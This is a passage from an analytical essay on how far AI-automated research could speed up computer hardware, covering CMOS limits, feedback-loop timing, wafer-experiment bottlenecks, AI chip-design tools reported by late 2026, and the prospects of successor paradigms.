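Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips can improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm, CMOS, and about a million-fold before they approach the Landauer limit, though the second figure is generous for ordinary circuits. The first 100-fold is 6.6 doublings. If the first doubling took two years and each later one took 0.57 times as long as the one before, AI would exhaust the remaining improvement in CMOS in about four and a half years. The other 10,000-fold would have to come from other paradigms.

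As CMOS approached its limit, each doubling of performance would take more than twice as much research as the last, and the feedback loop between better hardware and more AI researchers would weaken. A reset would reduce the research needed for each doubling and let the loop speed up again. A level jump would help more than it did when humans did the research, because a tenfold gain in performance would also make it possible to run ten times as many AI researchers. But progress would still slow afterwards if the research needed for each further doubling kept growing by a factor of 2.2.

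### The end-of-history view

The blog Splitting Infinity expects the cost of useful computing to stop falling in perhaps 30 years, because engineers will have found the cheapest way to make a computer. The industry has tried an enormous number of techniques in over 60 years. For example, it twice considered and rejected X-rays for printing chips. No unconventional kind of computer has overtaken silicon, although the reward for building one would be huge. The author is uncertain about all this and considers optical computing the most promising contender, despite its large components.

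Splitting Infinity argues that AI would not change the outcome much, because two central tasks in chip design are NP-hard. One is simplifying a circuit's logic, and the other is placing its parts and routing the wires between them. No known method finds the best answer to every large NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. It also notes that Google's AI layout system reportedly shortened the wires on one chip by 6.2 per cent, but calls such benefits one-time gains, since a company that has stopped improving its chips designs each one only once.

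The argument from NP-hardness is weaker than it sounds. Engineers already settle for good layouts, and we can't infer how much better the best layout would be from how hard it is to find. The argument is also about how to arrange switches, while a new paradigm needs a different kind of switch.

The long record of failed alternatives is a better argument, but some alternatives, such as reversible computing, have received very little effort. A reader of the blog objected that much of the post feels like "if it were possible, someone would have figured it out by now". Cheap AI labour would be most useful on ideas that nobody has pursued for long, including any that look worse than they are because of lock-in.

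### How long one turn of the loop takes

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "generation time" to mean how long a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle. This can be seconds when an AI rewrites its surrounding software, months when it designs a better training method, and decades when it designs a successor to EUV lithography.

Models that ignore generation time can predict infinite progress by a fixed date. In an example the paper takes from computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. If returns diminish at the historical rate, each doubling takes 0.57 times as long as the last, and the total rises only to about 4.7 years.

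Infinite progress by a fixed date requires the loop to go round infinitely many times, so successive turns must shorten quickly. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit. If turns can't be shorter than some minimum, infinite progress by a fixed date is impossible, however much each turn achieves. If every turn also brings the same percentage gain, growth settles down to a constant rate.

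Suppose each cycle of the chip loop takes at least a year and brings one doubling. The first doubling then takes 2 years, the second takes 1.14 years, and each later one takes a year, so the 100-fold gain left in CMOS takes 7.7 years instead of 4.5. That would still be very fast, close to the pace Nordhaus found for price-performance between 1985 and 1995.

A new chip design plausibly takes at least a year to be produced at scale on an existing manufacturing process. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips as are already in use takes about 12 months. A new paradigm takes much longer. Shalf estimates that even a new transistor within CMOS takes about ten years to get from the laboratory into production.

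### A 20-year path with unlimited thinking

Suppose it takes 20 years to get from the first working device to volume production, and 30 per cent of that time is thinking. If AI did the thinking instantly, the process would still take 14 years, making it 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43, times as fast. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies the same formula to chip design. If writing the design takes 20 per cent of a project, a tool that writes it 20 times as fast makes the project about 1.24 times as fast, and an infinitely fast tool makes it 1.25 times as fast.

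AI could also shorten the other 14 years. The table divides them up with invented figures.

| What changes | Thinking | Experiments | Pilot production | Building the factory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 20 years |
| Unlimited thinking | 0 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 14 years |
| Simulation also replaces half the experiments | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 years |
| Parallel work also halves the time for the rest | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 years |

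In this example, better experiments save as much time as unlimited thinking. How much time better experiments could save in practice depends partly on how long a wafer takes to process. Wang cites a 2021 industry figure of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. If a full run takes 16 weeks and each result determines the next experiment, researchers can complete only about 32 rounds in ten years. They can sometimes test a few steps alone more quickly, but a complete circuit needs the full run.

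Running experiments in parallel saves time but uses more wafers. Suppose engineers want to find the right temperature for one step to within about a thousandth of the possible range, and each wafer shows only whether its temperature was too high or too low.

| Wafers in each round | Rounds | Total wafers | Time at 16 weeks a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 160 weeks |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 80 weeks |
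| 31 | 2 | 62 | 32 weeks |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 16 weeks |

The first halving of the time takes five extra wafers, and the last takes 961. Real processes have many settings that affect one another, so trying every combination at once quickly becomes impossible. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how such limits could slow or prevent an acceleration after AI automates research. It adds that AI systems might compensate by getting better at choosing which research to do.

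Simulation is reliable only when researchers already understand the device well. Even Vaire's reversible chip, which used ordinary transistors, saved less energy than simulations had predicted. Relying on simulation is riskier with new materials. To predict the trouble with IBM's lead junctions, a simulation would have had to include other metals slowly diffusing into the lead during storage.

Pilot production also depends on manufacturing experience. AI might learn more from each wafer, but it would still have to process wafers to gain that experience. Twenty years is not an especially pessimistic assumption, since the MOS transistor took longer to replace bipolar circuits in mainframes.

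### What AI had done by late 2026

The largest claims come from companies that sell chip design software. Wang reports that Cadence claims up to a tenfold productivity gain on some design and checking tasks, and says one checking loop went from five weeks to less than a day. Synopsys claims to reach validated RTL, a description of the circuit's logic in code, up to 50 times faster. Wang stresses that these are the vendors' own figures for selected tasks, and that none measures the time to deliver a whole chip.

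AI agents have also designed complete processors. The Verkor team's first paper described an agent that designed a fairly simple processor, which *CHIA* (2026) lists as running at 1.5 gigahertz and able to run Linux. The developers admit that this agent reasoned poorly about architecture and timing and needed very precise specifications. The team's *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports that a newer version designed an AI accelerator in 80 hours. Making the chip itself would take weeks.

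*Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) tested commercial agents with software that turns ordinary program code into RTL, and found the combination promising when the agents refined the RTL afterwards. It names OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, announced in August 2026, as an industrial example of this approach, but OpenAI had released no details of how it designed the chip.

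Independent checks are scarce. Wang finds that agents still have difficulty on benchmarks that require them to repair hardware designs or take a design through several stages. He also calculates that AI might cut the time needed to take a chip to tested silicon by 14 to 50 per cent by about 2031, in hypothetical scenarios that assume manufacturing itself becomes at most 10 per cent faster.

The largest saving may come from catching mistakes before manufacturing. In a vendor-sponsored survey from 2024 that Wang cites, only 14 per cent of chip projects worked on the first attempt. Each repeat takes months, so catching mistakes early would help any paradigm whose behaviour designers can predict.

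There is much less to report on new devices and materials, and no AI system appears to have found a new kind of switch that outperforms the silicon transistor. The ten-year roadmap by Chen and colleagues suggests combining AI with the laws of physics to model everything from materials to chips, but it describes a lack of shared benchmarks, data and fast enough solvers. Its target is a 1,000-fold gain in AI efficiency, or about one doubling a year, which includes gains from better AI models as well as better hardware.

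### Whether AI would improve CMOS first

AI learns most easily from many examples and quick automatic tests, and CMOS design offers both. Davidson and colleagues expect chip research to be harder to automate than software, because experts pass on much of their knowledge in person and experiments are physical. Both problems are worse for a paradigm with few experts and no factories. Current projects accordingly apply AI to conventional chip design. *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) uses agents to improve a processor core, and *ChipOmni* (2026) presents an agent for general chip design work.

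Silicon factories benefit too. Wang cites a claim by Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys that they made certain calculations for lithography masks 40 to 60 times faster, and an industry estimate that AI raises the throughput of some factory equipment by 3 to 5 per cent. Neither gain raises chip output by the same proportion, but both help silicon, the incumbent paradigm.

Challengers would therefore have to beat chips that improve faster. If AI achieved the remaining 100-fold improvement in CMOS, a device ten times better than today's chips would be ten times worse than the CMOS chips it had to replace. This could happen even if AI worked on every challenger at the same time, because changes to CMOS reach production sooner.

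AI could still weaken some of silicon's advantages as the incumbent. AI already writes code cheaply, which lowers the cost of moving programs to new hardware. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* predicts that agents will adopt better design methods without the habits that hold human designers back. Agents can also work on unconventional hardware. For example, *ChipOmni* cites a system that designs metasurfaces, which are finely patterned surfaces that control light.

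Once AI had exhausted CMOS, a successor would also no longer have to compete with an improving technology, but it might not be ready in time. On the assumptions used above, CMOS reaches its limit after 4.5 to 7.7 years, while a successor that starts from its first working device at the same time needs 8 to 14. Progress would then pause for between a few months and almost a decade. Carbon nanotubes, photonic processors and reversible chips already have working devices, so they may need less time, but nobody knows whether any of them would make further research more productive.
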